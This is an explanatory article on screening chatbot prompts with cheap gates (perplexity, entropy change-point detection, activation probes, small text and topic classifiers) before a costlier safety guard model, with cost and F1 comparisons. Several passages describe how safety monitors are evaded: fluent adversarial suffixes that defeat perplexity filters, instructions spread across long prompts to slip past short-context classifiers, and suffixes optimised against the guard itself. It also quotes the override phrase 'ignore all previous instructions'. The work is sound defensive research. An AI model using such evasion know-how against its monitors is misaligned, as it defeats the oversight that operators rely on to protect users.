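# Screening prompts with a cheap detector before a safety model: guard calls saved, combined F1, and how to compare gates on mostly benign traffic

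## Why a safety model is placed behind a cheap detector

Companies that serve chatbots and other products built on large language models often run a second model used only to detect unsafe content, called a guard, guardrail or safeguard. The guard classifies a user's prompt as safe or unsafe before the main model answers. Because the guard is itself a language model, usually with billions of parameters, checking every prompt adds cost and delay, even though most prompts are harmless.

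One way to reduce the cost of guard calls is to put a much cheaper detector, the gate, in front of the guard. The gate scores every prompt and escalates to the guard those whose scores reach a chosen level, the gate threshold. It skips the rest, which the system treats as benign without calling the guard. The share of all prompts that the gate skips is the calls saved, equal to one minus the escalation rate. The gate and guard together form a hybrid, which is compared with a guard-only system, where every prompt goes to the guard.

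A gate can be a list of suspicious phrases, a small trained classifier, or a statistic such as perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word). The gate has to use little enough compute to run on every prompt. It also has to be fairly good at detecting attacks, because the guard can't stop an attack that the gate doesn't send to it.

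### What a guard does, and what one call costs

Meta's Llama Guard 4, a typical guard, has 12 billion parameters and accepts text and images. According to NVIDIA's documentation page *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, it writes out whether the content is safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, which categories of harm apply. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, whose largest version has 8 billion parameters, adds a middle verdict, "controversial", which an operator can count as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models, with roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters. These instead take a written policy from the developer along with the content, and reason about how the policy applies before giving a conclusion.

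Writing out that reasoning before the verdict takes a guard far longer than answering in a word, because a language model produces text one token at a time. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a range of guards on inputs processed eight at a time. Llama Guard 4 took 62 milliseconds per input and wrote three or four tokens on average. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 64 milliseconds and wrote about twelve tokens. GuardReasoner-8B, which writes a rationale before its verdict, took 792 milliseconds and wrote 285 tokens.

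*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure for Qwen3Guard-8B, 423 to 486 milliseconds per call depending on input length, on a single A100 data-center graphics processor. This agrees with the lower figure, even though the team was promoting a small rival model of its own. When they gave the guard eight inputs at once, it processed 14 a second, or about 71 milliseconds each. The time per call is roughly how long a user waits, while the time per input in a batch is the machine time the operator pays for. Their test also shows that size is a poor guide to speed. ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, answered short inputs in 85 milliseconds because it writes a single "Yes" or "No".

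On humbler hardware the picture is similar. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) gives 50 to 90 milliseconds for guards of 7 to 9 billion parameters on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Without a graphics processor, the same kind of guard needs seconds per call, as *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) notes. Some operators use a general-purpose model as the judge instead. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Send a SCOUT First*, put a call to GPT-4o at around 1.5 seconds. On their benchmark of 450 inputs, GPT-4o needed 656 seconds in total, and a scanner built from keywords and text patterns needed a tenth of a second. (The scanner was also wrong about nearly half of the inputs.)

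These times add up over many prompts. A million prompts occupy a processor for almost 18 hours at 64 milliseconds each, and for 220 hours at 792 milliseconds. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an early version of Anthropic's defense against attempts to extract weapons information, estimated that running classifiers on all traffic added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model. OpenAI reported that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total compute in some of its launches, even though smaller classifiers already chose part of what the reasoning model read.

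### How rare unsafe prompts are

Most of that money is spent checking benign prompts. Prevalence is the share of prompts that are attacks or otherwise unsafe. If it is 1%, then 99 of every 100 guard calls in a guard-only system go to benign prompts.

Anthropic has published two measurements that bear on the real figure. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that switching on the classifiers would have made the chatbot refuse an additional 0.38% of 5,000 conversations, or about 19, sampled at random from free and paying users of Claude.ai. The second measurement is much larger and more recent. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a newer system as a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting what users saw. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, it flagged 0.05% of queries.

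Both numbers are flag rates, not prevalences, so they include harmless conversations that the classifiers flagged by mistake and leave out harmful ones that they missed. They also depend on the threshold the developers chose. Both systems looked only for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A guard that also covers harassment, fraud or self-harm will receive more prompts that it should flag, perhaps many more. But the figures do support the conclusion that, for a narrow and serious category of harm, an operator should expect well under one unsafe prompt in a hundred.

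The same deployment shows that a first stage can raise many false alarms and still be useful. Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe as their gate, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic, roughly 110 exchanges for each one that the full system flagged. That false-alarm rate would be very poor for a final verdict, but the gate still kept more than 94% of traffic away from the more compute-intensive classifier.

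### An older idea

Running a lightweight test before a more computationally demanding one predates language models. In 2001, Paul Viola and Michael Jones published a method for rapid object detection, best known for finding faces, that had to examine many small windows in every image, nearly all of them without a face. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how a lightweight layer rejected the vast majority of these negatives, so only the ambiguous cases needed the heavier computation. Such a sequence is called a cascade. Zhang and colleagues name FrugalGPT, which routes queries among cheaper and more expensive language models, as one later descendant. Moderation teams also use cascades. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content about biology or self-harm for its reasoning model to review. In the talk *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026), the delivery company DoorDash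 described fast models that handle the obvious chat messages before a language model scores the harder ones.

In a cascade like FrugalGPT, the cheap model can give the final answer to anything it handles well. The gate is closer to the face detector, because the only final answer it can give is "benign". Zhang and colleagues object to fixed cascades because the system inherits the first detector's mistakes wherever that detector is confident. Their design instead chooses among several detectors for each input. The objection still applies to a single gate, and the practical question is how many confident mistakes the gate makes.

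### Two prompts on their way through

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, placed a gate in front of Meta's LLaMA Guard and tested it on 17,297 prompts. The gate tracks how uncertain the main model is about each next token as it reads the prompt, and its score rises when that uncertainty stays above its usual level. If the score is at or above the gate threshold, the system calls the guard; otherwise, it predicts that the prompt is benign.

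Suppose the threshold is 20 (the scores here are invented). A user asks which river runs through Vienna, and the score never rises above 4. The gate skips the prompt, so the main model answers and the guard doesn't run. Then someone asks for instructions for building a weapon and adds a suffix, a string of text that a program has optimized to make the model comply. Uncertainty rises where the suffix begins and stays high, so the score reaches 35 and the gate escalates the prompt to the guard. The guard classifies it as unsafe, and the system flags it.

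The detector can misjudge other prompts. A harmless question in an unusual mix of languages might score 25 and go to the guard, which clears it, so the mistake only adds one guard call. An attack with a smoother suffix might score 15 and never reach the guard, which might have caught it.

In this basic form, the hybrid flags a prompt only if the gate fires and the guard then classifies the prompt as unsafe. As long as the guard gives the same result on the same prompt, the guard alone would also flag every prompt the hybrid flags. Adding the gate can therefore reduce both the guard's correct detections and its false alarms, but it cannot increase either.

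### Counting the results

Each prompt has one of four outcomes, depending on whether it is an attack and whether the system flags it. The invented counts below show the outcomes for 10,000 prompts run through both systems. Of these prompts, 100 are attacks, a prevalence of 1%.

| Final result | Guard-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, flagged (true positive, TP) | 90 | 86 |
| Attack, not flagged (false negative, FN) | 10 | 14 |
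| Benign, flagged (false positive, FP) | 99 | 90 |
| Benign, not flagged (true negative, TN) | 9,801 | 9,810 |
| Guard calls | 10,000 | 6,000 |

A benign prompt that isn't flagged is a true negative whether or not the gate sends it to the guard. Missed harmful prompts and false alarms hurt different people, and papers use different names for them. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of missing harmful content residual risk, and counts false alarms and the delay a guard adds as lost usability.

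Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks, TP/(TP+FP). Guard-only has a precision of 90/189, or 48%, and the hybrid has 86/176, or 49%. Recall is the share of attacks that the system flags, TP/(TP+FN), which is 90% for guard-only and 86% for the hybrid. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the system flags, FP/(FP+TN), which is 1.0% for guard-only and 0.9% for the hybrid. Retained recall is the share of the attacks caught by the guard alone that the hybrid still catches, here 86/90, or 96%. In exchange for the lower recall, the gate saves 40% of the guard calls.

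F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of them is low. In terms of the counts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Guard-only has an F1 of 180/289 and the hybrid has an F1 of 172/276, both of which round to 0.623. The hybrid F1 has to cover all 10,000 prompts, because computing it on only the 6,000 escalated prompts would leave out every attack the gate skipped, which is the damage a gate can do. Although the scores are tied, the hybrid misses four more attacks than guard-only, offset by nine fewer false alarms.

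Real guards show the same tradeoff between precision and recall. When Liu and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard-8B's "controversial" verdicts as unsafe, the guard caught 95% of harmful requests and had an F1 of 76.5 out of 100. When they counted those verdicts as safe, recall fell to 78% and F1 rose to 83.7.

These definitions also make it possible to estimate prevalence from a flag rate such as Anthropic's. Flag rate times precision and prevalence times recall both equal the share of traffic that the system correctly flags, so prevalence equals flag rate times precision, divided by recall. If half of the flags in the December 2025 deployment were right, and the system caught four in five of the exchanges it should have, then its 0.05% flag rate would imply a prevalence of about 0.03%. Both assumptions are guesses, and the estimate is proportional to the assumed precision and inversely proportional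 to the assumed recall.

Precision depends heavily on prevalence. The guard from the table, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, has a precision of 99% on a test set in which half the prompts are attacks. In traffic with one attack per thousand prompts, its precision is 8%, because false alarms from the many benign prompts far outnumber the attacks it catches. Researchers mostly test on sets that are roughly half attacks. The main benchmark of Alshaalan and Rodrigues has 1,012 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts for each model, and Zhang and colleagues' benchmark has 255 attacks and 195 benign inputs, so a precision or F1 from either does not carry over directly to a live service.

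## Choosing a detector cheap enough to run on every prompt

A gate adds little compute if it reuses the next-token predictions or internal activations that the main model already produces while reading the prompt. The other option is to run a separate model much smaller than the guard.

Gates also differ in what triggers them. Perplexity and entropy gates flag unusual text, while probes and text classifiers flag whatever their developers labeled as positive for training, which might be harmful content, the wording of an attack, or a sensitive topic.

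### Perplexity, over the whole prompt or in windows

A token's loss is the negative log of the probability the model assigned to it. The loss is near zero for a token with a probability close to 1, and about 6.9 for a token with a probability of 0.001. Global perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over all the user's tokens.

Perplexity filtering catches attacks that look like gibberish. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an early method for generating adversarial suffixes, swaps tokens to make the main model comply, often producing strings no person would write. But perplexity is averaged over the whole prompt, so the ordinary text before a suffix lowers the score. Suppose a prompt has 30 ordinary tokens with an average loss of 3, followed by a ten-token suffix with an average loss of 7. The overall average is 4, for a perplexity of about 55. A harmless question in a language the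 scoring model handles poorly could easily score as high.

Windowed perplexity reduces the dilution. The gate cuts the prompt into consecutive blocks of fixed length, averages the loss within each block, and takes the highest average as the score. With blocks of ten tokens, the prompt above scores 7, because one block contains exactly the suffix. With blocks of 20, the last block mixes ten suffix tokens with ten ordinary ones, and the score drops to 5. With very short blocks, one rare name or typing error can push the score too high.

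Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried blocks of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens on six chat models. The best length was 1 for two of the models, 10 for three and 15 for one, so an operator can't copy the block length from someone else's system. Blocks of 20 did worst on every model.

Neither version detects attacks well when they are written to read smoothly. AutoDAN, a later attack program, chooses each suffix token both to produce a harmful answer and to keep the text readable. AdvPrompter trains a small language model to write the suffixes. To test this weakness, Alshaalan and Rodrigues sampled benign prompts with the same perplexity distribution as the smoother attacks. They measured separation with AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign prompt. Global perplexity had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

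Its F1 on the same test was 0.67 for all six models. Because half the prompts were attacks, a detector that flagged every prompt would get the same F1, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. That detector would save no guard calls if used as a gate, since every prompt would still go to the safety model.

The design of the test guaranteed a result near chance, so the result is little evidence of how well perplexity works on traffic where attackers still use gibberish. It does show that perplexity offers no protection once attackers match the perplexity of their prompts to that of ordinary ones, and programs that do this matching have been public for years.

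### A running sum of entropy

The gate that Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose, CPD Online (CPD stands for change-point detection), uses the same predictions differently. Loss depends on which token came next. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was beforehand, whatever came next:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and p is the probability the model gives to each. Entropy is zero if one token has a probability of 1, 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and 2.3 if ten are. The method is based on the idea that an attacker who wants a fluent suffix needs places where many tokens are plausible, because those places give more options to optimize over. Such a suffix should therefore keep entropy high for many tokens in a row, even if none of them is surprising.

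Whether an entropy counts as high depends on the model and on the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator puts before every user message. So CPD computes its baseline from the entropies at the system prompt's tokens. The center is their median, and the spread is their median absolute deviation (the median distance from that center), multiplied by 1.4826 to match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. Using medians keeps a few unusual tokens from distorting the baseline.

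Each user token then gets a standardized score, Z, which is its entropy minus the center, divided by the spread. CPD adds these up in a running sum that cannot fall below zero:

W = max(0, previous W + Z − k)

W starts at zero, and k is an adjustable allowance called slack, which is zero in the main tests. The prompt's score is the highest value W reaches. The statistician E. S. Page published this kind of test, known as CUSUM, in 1954 to detect lasting shifts in a series of measurements.

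Suppose, as an invented example, that the system prompt has five tokens with entropies of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 4.0. The median is 2.0, and the distances from it are 1.0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 2.0. The median distance is 0.5, so the spread is 0.5 × 1.4826, or 0.74. A user then sends eight tokens, the last four of which are an adversarial suffix.

| Token | Entropy | Z | W (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | −0.54 | 0 |
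| 2 | 2.3 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 5 (suffix begins) | 3.2 | 1.62 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.35 | 3.10 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 1.08 | 4.18 |
| 8 | 3.4 | 1.89 | 6.07 |

At token 3 the sum would have been −0.27, so it resets to zero. Without the reset, a long ordinary opening would build up a negative sum that a suffix would have to cancel before the score could rise above zero. From token 5 on, every token adds to the sum, and the prompt scores 6.07. With a threshold of 5, the gate fires at token 8.

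A harmless prompt might have one token with an entropy of 4.5 and all its other tokens at or below the baseline. That token has a Z of 3.37, far above any in the suffix, so a detector that scored tokens individually would rank the harmless prompt as more suspicious than the one with the suffix. Under CPD, the harmless prompt scores at most 3.37 and stays below the threshold.

The last reset before the alarm also gives an estimate of where the suffix starts. In the example, the last zero is at token 3, so the estimate is token 4, one token early. Of the prompts on which CPD fired on LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% were attacks where it fired only inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed perplexity. A gate doesn't need the location, but an operator could use it to cut out the suffix or investigate an alarm.

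Lowering the slack, k, makes the gate more sensitive. The example prompt scores 3.94 at k = 0.5, where each token must exceed the baseline by more than half a unit to raise the score, and 9.30 at k = −0.5. Lower slack also did better in the tests, with average F1 across the six models of about 0.77 at k = 0.5, 0.81 at k = 0 and 0.85 at k = −0.5. Alshaalan and Rodrigues still use k = 0 for their main results because a negative value falls outside the classical method.

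Another risk of negative slack is that it raises the scores of longer prompts. At k = −0.5, the sum rises by half a unit per token even when entropy stays at the baseline, so long prompts score higher than short ones whatever they contain. Even at k = 0, random fluctuations have more chances to produce a high score in a longer prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched benign prompts to attacks by perplexity rather than length, so if the attacks were longer on average, length could account for some of the gain. An operator whose users paste in long documents should check how scores grow with length before copying a threshold.

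### How the entropy gate did on a balanced test

The balanced test set had 1,012 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts. Each attack was a malicious request followed by a suffix from one of five attack programs: 312 from AdvPrompter, 100 from BEAST, and 200 each from GCG, AutoDAN and AutoDAN-HGA. Half of the benign prompts came from TyDiQA, a set of questions in many languages, and half from OpenOrca, a set of instructions. Alshaalan and Rodrigues split the data into five parts, chose the threshold with the best F1 on four of them, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. The figures below are averages over the five parts, and each F1 score is followed by its standard deviation.

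| Model | F1, best windowed perplexity | F1, CPD | AUROC, same window | AUROC, CPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 ± 0.05 | 0.77 ± 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 ± 0.05 | 0.80 ± 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 ± 0.02 | 0.85 ± 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 ± 0.06 | 0.85 ± 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

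CPD's F1 ranged from 0.77 to 0.85, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the best windowed perplexity. CPD was ahead on five models and level on Vicuna-7B, where its AUROC was lower. Its lead is clearest on the two LLaMA models. On Vicuna-13B and the Qwen models, the lead is smaller than the variation between the five parts of the data, and it disappears at k = 0 when the threshold is applied to an attack family left out of the tuning. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the test doesn't show how entropy behaves in current ones.

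CPD differs from windowed perplexity both in the signal (entropy instead of loss) and in the way it combines tokens (a running sum instead of a block average). Alshaalan and Rodrigues separated the two on LLaMA-2-7B:

| Way of combining tokens | F1 with token loss | F1 with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum | 0.874 | 0.818 |
| Highest single token | 0.734 | 0.699 |

The running sum added 12 to 14 points of F1 whichever signal it used, so the gain comes from adding up evidence over many tokens. Entropy, the signal the method is named for, did worse than loss both with and without the running sum, and using it lowered the method's F1 by almost six points on this model. Alshaalan and Rodrigues say they keep entropy because the system prompt supplies a natural baseline for it and not for loss. This is convenient, but someone building such a gate has good reason to try the running sum on loss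 first, especially since loss needs only one probability per token.

### Linear probes on the main model's activations

While a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, that encode information about the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results plus a constant, and converts the total into a probability that the text is harmful. The weights are learned from examples labeled harmful or harmless. Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

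The probe produces a score at every token, but the operator needs one score for the whole prompt. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several ways of producing that single score in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which tried to elicit information about building biological weapons.

The simplest method averages the activations over all tokens. Like global perplexity, it fails on long prompts, because ten dangerous tokens in a thousand make up only 1% of the average. The second method scores each token separately and keeps a moving average that weights each new score and the previous average equally. The highest value the moving average reaches becomes the prompt's score. A third method appends a question asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and reads the activations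 at the end of that question. The team also tried retraining a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier, which isn't a linear probe but shares nearly all of its computation with the main model.

They compared these detectors with separate classifiers of different sizes. The compute figures below are shares of the main model's compute, and are only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential.

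| Detector | Cost | Detection performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on averaged activations | 0.1% | Below a separate model costing 0.6% |
| Probe with moving average | 0.1% | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on an appended question | 3% | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to a separate model costing 25% |

The two probes that use 0.1% of the compute have the same weights, so the large difference between them comes entirely from how they combine tokens. As with CPD, it matters a great deal how they handle a short dangerous passage in a long text.

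Cunningham and colleagues address this concern in training in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their labels apply to a whole exchange, meaning the user's prompt and the model's answer, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's score toward 50% throughout the shared paragraph, because half of the exchanges that begin with it are labeled harmful.

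They made two changes. The first averages the raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger the probe by itself. The second is a softmax-weighted loss, which weights each position in proportion to the exponential of its smoothed score, so the tokens with the highest scores count most in training. If three positions have smoothed scores of −2, −1 and 3, their weights are about 0.7%, 1.8% and 97.6%. In a harmful exchange, the probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for giving the harmless opening a low score, as long as it gives the harmful part a high one. In a harmless exchange, one confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, so training lowers its score.

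Both changes reduced the share of attacks that got past the probe, and the two together worked best. Reading all the layers also worked better than reading only some. With its threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats, the full probe on Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of the harmful exchanges in a set of roughly 7,000 attack attempts. It did better than a separate classifier built on a small internal model, and almost as well as one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe did raise more false alarms on benign scientific questions. In a gate, these false alarms only lead to extra guard calls, though a service for biologists could make a lot of them.

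Putting a probe on every layer of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a guard, takes about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many. A probe gate adds so little compute that Anthropic's production system can run one on all its traffic, and nearly all the compute for screening goes to the guard calls the gate triggers.

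A probe trained on weapons questions may not respond to fraud or harassment, so a guard that covers many kinds of harm needs either one probe trained on all of them or several probes. The comparison with separate models used attacks written by people who were targeting other models and didn't know about the probes. Someone who targets the probe directly might do better, partly because it reads the activations of the same model the attacker is already trying to manipulate.

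### Small text classifiers

A separate classifier takes the text as input and doesn't use the main model. Most classifiers in use are encoders related to BERT, a 2018 language model. They convert a whole prompt into a list of numbers in a single pass, without generating text. A final layer turns those numbers into a probability for each label.

In *JavelinGuard*, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) describe five designs of this sort, most with around 400 million parameters. They work at Javelin, a security vendor, and one of their nine test sets is their own. On that set of 3,927 prompts, their best design missed 8.7% of attacks, flagged 1.9% of benign prompts and took 39 milliseconds. Their fastest design took 16 milliseconds but missed 28% of attacks. GPT-4o, given a short, unrefined instruction, took 801 milliseconds and missed 30%.

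These classifiers seem to need very little compute next to GPT-4o, but a gate should be compared with the guard actually in use. A guard that answers in one word can take only 60 to 90 milliseconds per prompt, so a 39-millisecond gate in front of it would cancel much of the saving. These times come from different hardware, so parameter counts give a fairer comparison. A classifier with 400 million parameters needs about a twentieth of the compute per token of an 8-billion-parameter guard. That is still a useful reduction, though a probe needs far less compute.

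Some smaller classifiers miss many attacks. Datta and Rajasekar tested two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on their own test set and on ToxicChat, a public set of 10,165 user prompts. The version with 86 million parameters missed 47% of the attacks in their set and 18% in ToxicChat, and the version with 22 million missed 43% and 24%. At the thresholds they used, a hybrid with the larger version as its gate could catch at most 53% of the attacks in their set, however good the guard. An operator could lower the threshold and accept more guard calls. That would not be an option if the classifier gave the final verdict.

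At the lower end of the range, *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) averages the outputs of three small networks with 47 million parameters in total. It runs in about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, with no graphics card. On JBB-Behaviors, a public set of 200 requests, it reached an AUROC of 0.747, which is well above chance but weak for deciding which prompts skip the guard. The paper also cites a detector smaller than one megabyte that uses only short sequences of characters. In its developer's test, that detector had an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.59 for Prompt Guard 2. Such results depend heavily on the test set, and a tiny detector can do very well when attacks share recognizable wording.

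During training, an early version of GuardNet scored an F1 of around 0.95 on most of its data sources but only around 0.65 on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful content. Neves and colleagues conclude that this is a hard limit for such shallow networks. That is plausible, because a small network can learn phrases that recur across attacks, such as "ignore all previous instructions", but judging whether a plainly worded request is dangerous takes knowledge of chemistry, medicine or crime that a few million parameters can't hold.

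Many small classifiers also read only a limited amount of text at a time, often 512 tokens. Neves and colleagues describe an attack that spreads its instructions across a long prompt so that no single stretch looks suspicious. The attack got past the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 every time.

### Classifiers for topic

OpenAI's gate checks only the topic of the content, which is easier than detecting attacks or harm. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a first tier that determines whether content relates to biological and chemical risks or to cybersecurity. Content on those topics goes to a second tier, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies it using OpenAI's list of threats and blocks the high-risk cases. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the model OpenAI released in September 2026.

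Recognizing that a text is about viruses takes much less understanding than deciding whether it would help someone weaponize one, so a small model can do it reliably. The topic also tends to survive changes in wording, so the gate should escalate a request about viruses whether it is phrased politely or followed by a gibberish suffix. However, the gate also sends every harmless question on the subject to the guard. These questions may be a small share of a general chatbot's traffic, but they would be most of the traffic in a tool for microbiologists, where the gate would save almost no guard calls. A topic gate also doesn't help with harms that have no particular subject, such as harassment.

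OpenAI now builds some of these topic classifiers on activations. In the GPT-5.6 family, Sol and Terra use activation-based classifiers alongside an updated version of the older ones, while Luna, the lightest model, uses only the older kind. The system escalates a message if any classifier flags it, so adding a classifier can only reduce the number of skipped threats, but it also adds guard calls.

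OpenAI reports that the two tiers together caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult set of examples. The second tier only processes what the first escalates, so the first tier must have caught at least those shares. OpenAI hasn't published separate results for the first tier, so we don't know how many of the misses came from each tier. For cybersecurity, where the system missed nearly one case in five, a designer could use that split to decide whether to lower the gate threshold or improve the guard.

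### What each gate needs from the main model

A company that runs its own model can use any of these gates, but a company that buys access to someone else's model often receives only text, which rules out several of them.

| Gate | Needed from the main model | Needed from the operator | When the main model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Probability of each prompt token | Sample prompts to set a threshold | Set a new threshold |
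| CPD | All next-token probabilities at each prompt token | A fixed system prompt, and sample prompts to set a threshold | Recompute the baseline and set a new threshold |
| Linear probe | Activations at each token | Labeled training examples | Train a new probe |
| Text or topic classifier | Nothing | Labeled training examples, or a ready-made model | Keep the same classifier |

An operator without access to the target model's probabilities can still compute perplexity or entropy by running the prompt through a small open model. This requires an extra pass, and the scores reflect the small model's probabilities instead of the target's. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave open whether repeated sampling from a closed model could replace its probabilities.

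Even with full access, CPD can require extra computation. Software for serving language models commonly computes next-token probabilities only at the end of the prompt, because generating text needs no others. CPD needs them at every prompt token, so the operator has to turn on that computation, though it is still small next to a guard call. Detectors that use activations don't add this computation, since the model has to compute activations for every token anyway.

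The gates that reuse the main model's computation also can't finish until that model has read the prompt, while a text classifier can run before that model or at the same time.

### Unusual text and harmful text

The guard judges whether a prompt is harmful, while a perplexity or entropy gate measures whether its text is statistically odd. A prompt with an optimized attack suffix is both. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that ordinary and malicious requests both have entropies similar to the system prompt's, and that the suffix causes the shift. An entropy gate therefore misses harmful requests in ordinary words, such as a simple question about how to build a bomb.

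A gate that misses harmful requests in plain words can remove most of the guard's value. Suppose a guard on its own would catch 100 harmful prompts a day, 10 with an optimized suffix and 90 in plain words. The gate escalates 95% of prompts with a suffix and 20% of all others. If it can't tell plain harmful requests from ordinary ones, it escalates about 10 of the prompts with a suffix and 18 of the plain ones. It would catch as many plain ones by escalating one prompt in five at random. The hybrid then keeps around 28% of the guard's detections.

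The balanced test couldn't reveal this problem because all its attacks had suffixes and all its harmless prompts were ordinary questions and instructions. A fairer test of CPD as a gate for a general-purpose guard would add malicious requests with no suffix and count how many never reach the guard.

The entropy gate is a reasonable choice when the main model refuses the harmful requests that the gate skips, since skipping those does no direct harm. A well-trained model usually refuses a plain harmful request by itself, so the guard mainly adds protection against prompts that overcome the refusal, as optimized suffixes are designed to do. This argument is strongest for an operator who only wants to block harmful answers. It is weaker for one who also uses the guard's flags to find and ban abusive accounts, because skipped requests are never flagged. Suffixes also aren't the main way around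 a refusal. People can rewrite the whole request with a persuasive story or a false justification, and the gate may miss such a prompt because it can read smoothly throughout.

Some text classifiers have a similar gap by design. Datta and Rajasekar trained theirs to distinguish attack wording from toxic content, because they consider it a mistake to label an offensive message as a jailbreak (an attempt to get around the model's safety training). That is the right goal for a jailbreak detector. But if the same classifier were used as a gate for a guard that also covers hate speech, it would not send the offensive message to the guard.

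The gate should therefore aim to detect every kind of prompt the guard is meant to catch. A probe trained on the guard's own categories comes closest to this, and a topic classifier is enough for a guard that covers a few well-defined subjects. An entropy gate suits a guard meant only to stop optimized suffixes. If the guard covers more than that, the entropy gate works better as an additional trigger alongside a content-based gate, with the guard called when either one fires.

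## Setting the rule and threshold that send a prompt to the guard

The basic rule for combining a gate with a guard sends the guard only the prompts that score at or above the gate's threshold and treats the rest as safe. The combined system can therefore flag only prompts that the guard alone would also flag.

This limits what a gate can do against attacks aimed at the guard. Some of the GCG suffixes that Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested were optimized to fool LLaMA Guard as well as the main model. If CPD fires on one of these and the guard then clears it, the attack still gets through. They write in their conclusion that gating extends coverage to such attacks, but the basic rule can't do that. To catch them, the system would have to flag some prompts on the gate's score alone.

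### Combining the two recalls

The hybrid catches an attack if the gate escalates it and the guard then recognizes it:

hybrid recall = gate recall × guard recall on the escalated attacks

This formula needs the guard's recall on the attacks the gate escalates, which can differ from the overall recall that developers publish. Suppose the gate escalates 90 of 100 attacks and the guard, tested alone, catches 85 of the 100. Multiplying 0.90 by 0.85 gives 76.5%, but the true combined recall depends on how many of the ten skipped attacks the guard would have caught.

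| How the errors overlap | Skipped attacks the guard would have caught | Hybrid recall |
|---|---|---|
| The gate skips only attacks the guard misses too | 0 of 10 | 85% |
| The errors are independent | 8.5 of 10 on average | 76.5% |
| The gate skips only attacks the guard would catch | 10 of 10 | 75% |

The product is right only if the two detectors are independent, meaning the guard would do equally well on the attacks the gate escalates and the ones it skips. Two classifiers trained on similar examples probably miss many of the same disguised requests, in which case the product is too low. An entropy gate in front of a general-purpose guard skips harmful requests in plain words, which are often the ones the guard recognizes most easily, so the product is too high. An operator can find the real figure only by running both detectors on the same attacks.

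False alarms follow the same formula. A gate that escalates 10% of benign prompts and a guard that flags 1% of benign prompts would give the hybrid a false-positive rate of 0.1% if their errors were independent. In practice the rate will often be higher, because both may flag the same harmless prompts, such as a question about poisons.

### How a gate can improve on the guard

The hybrid can still do better overall than the guard alone if the gate removes many false alarms and few correct detections. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic saw this in a 2025 experiment, where they put several detectors that need little computation in front of a classifier built on their largest model. They varied the share of inputs that reached the large classifier and counted the rest as harmless. The best first stages were the probe with a moving average and the single retrained layer. Either one cut computation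 more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance.

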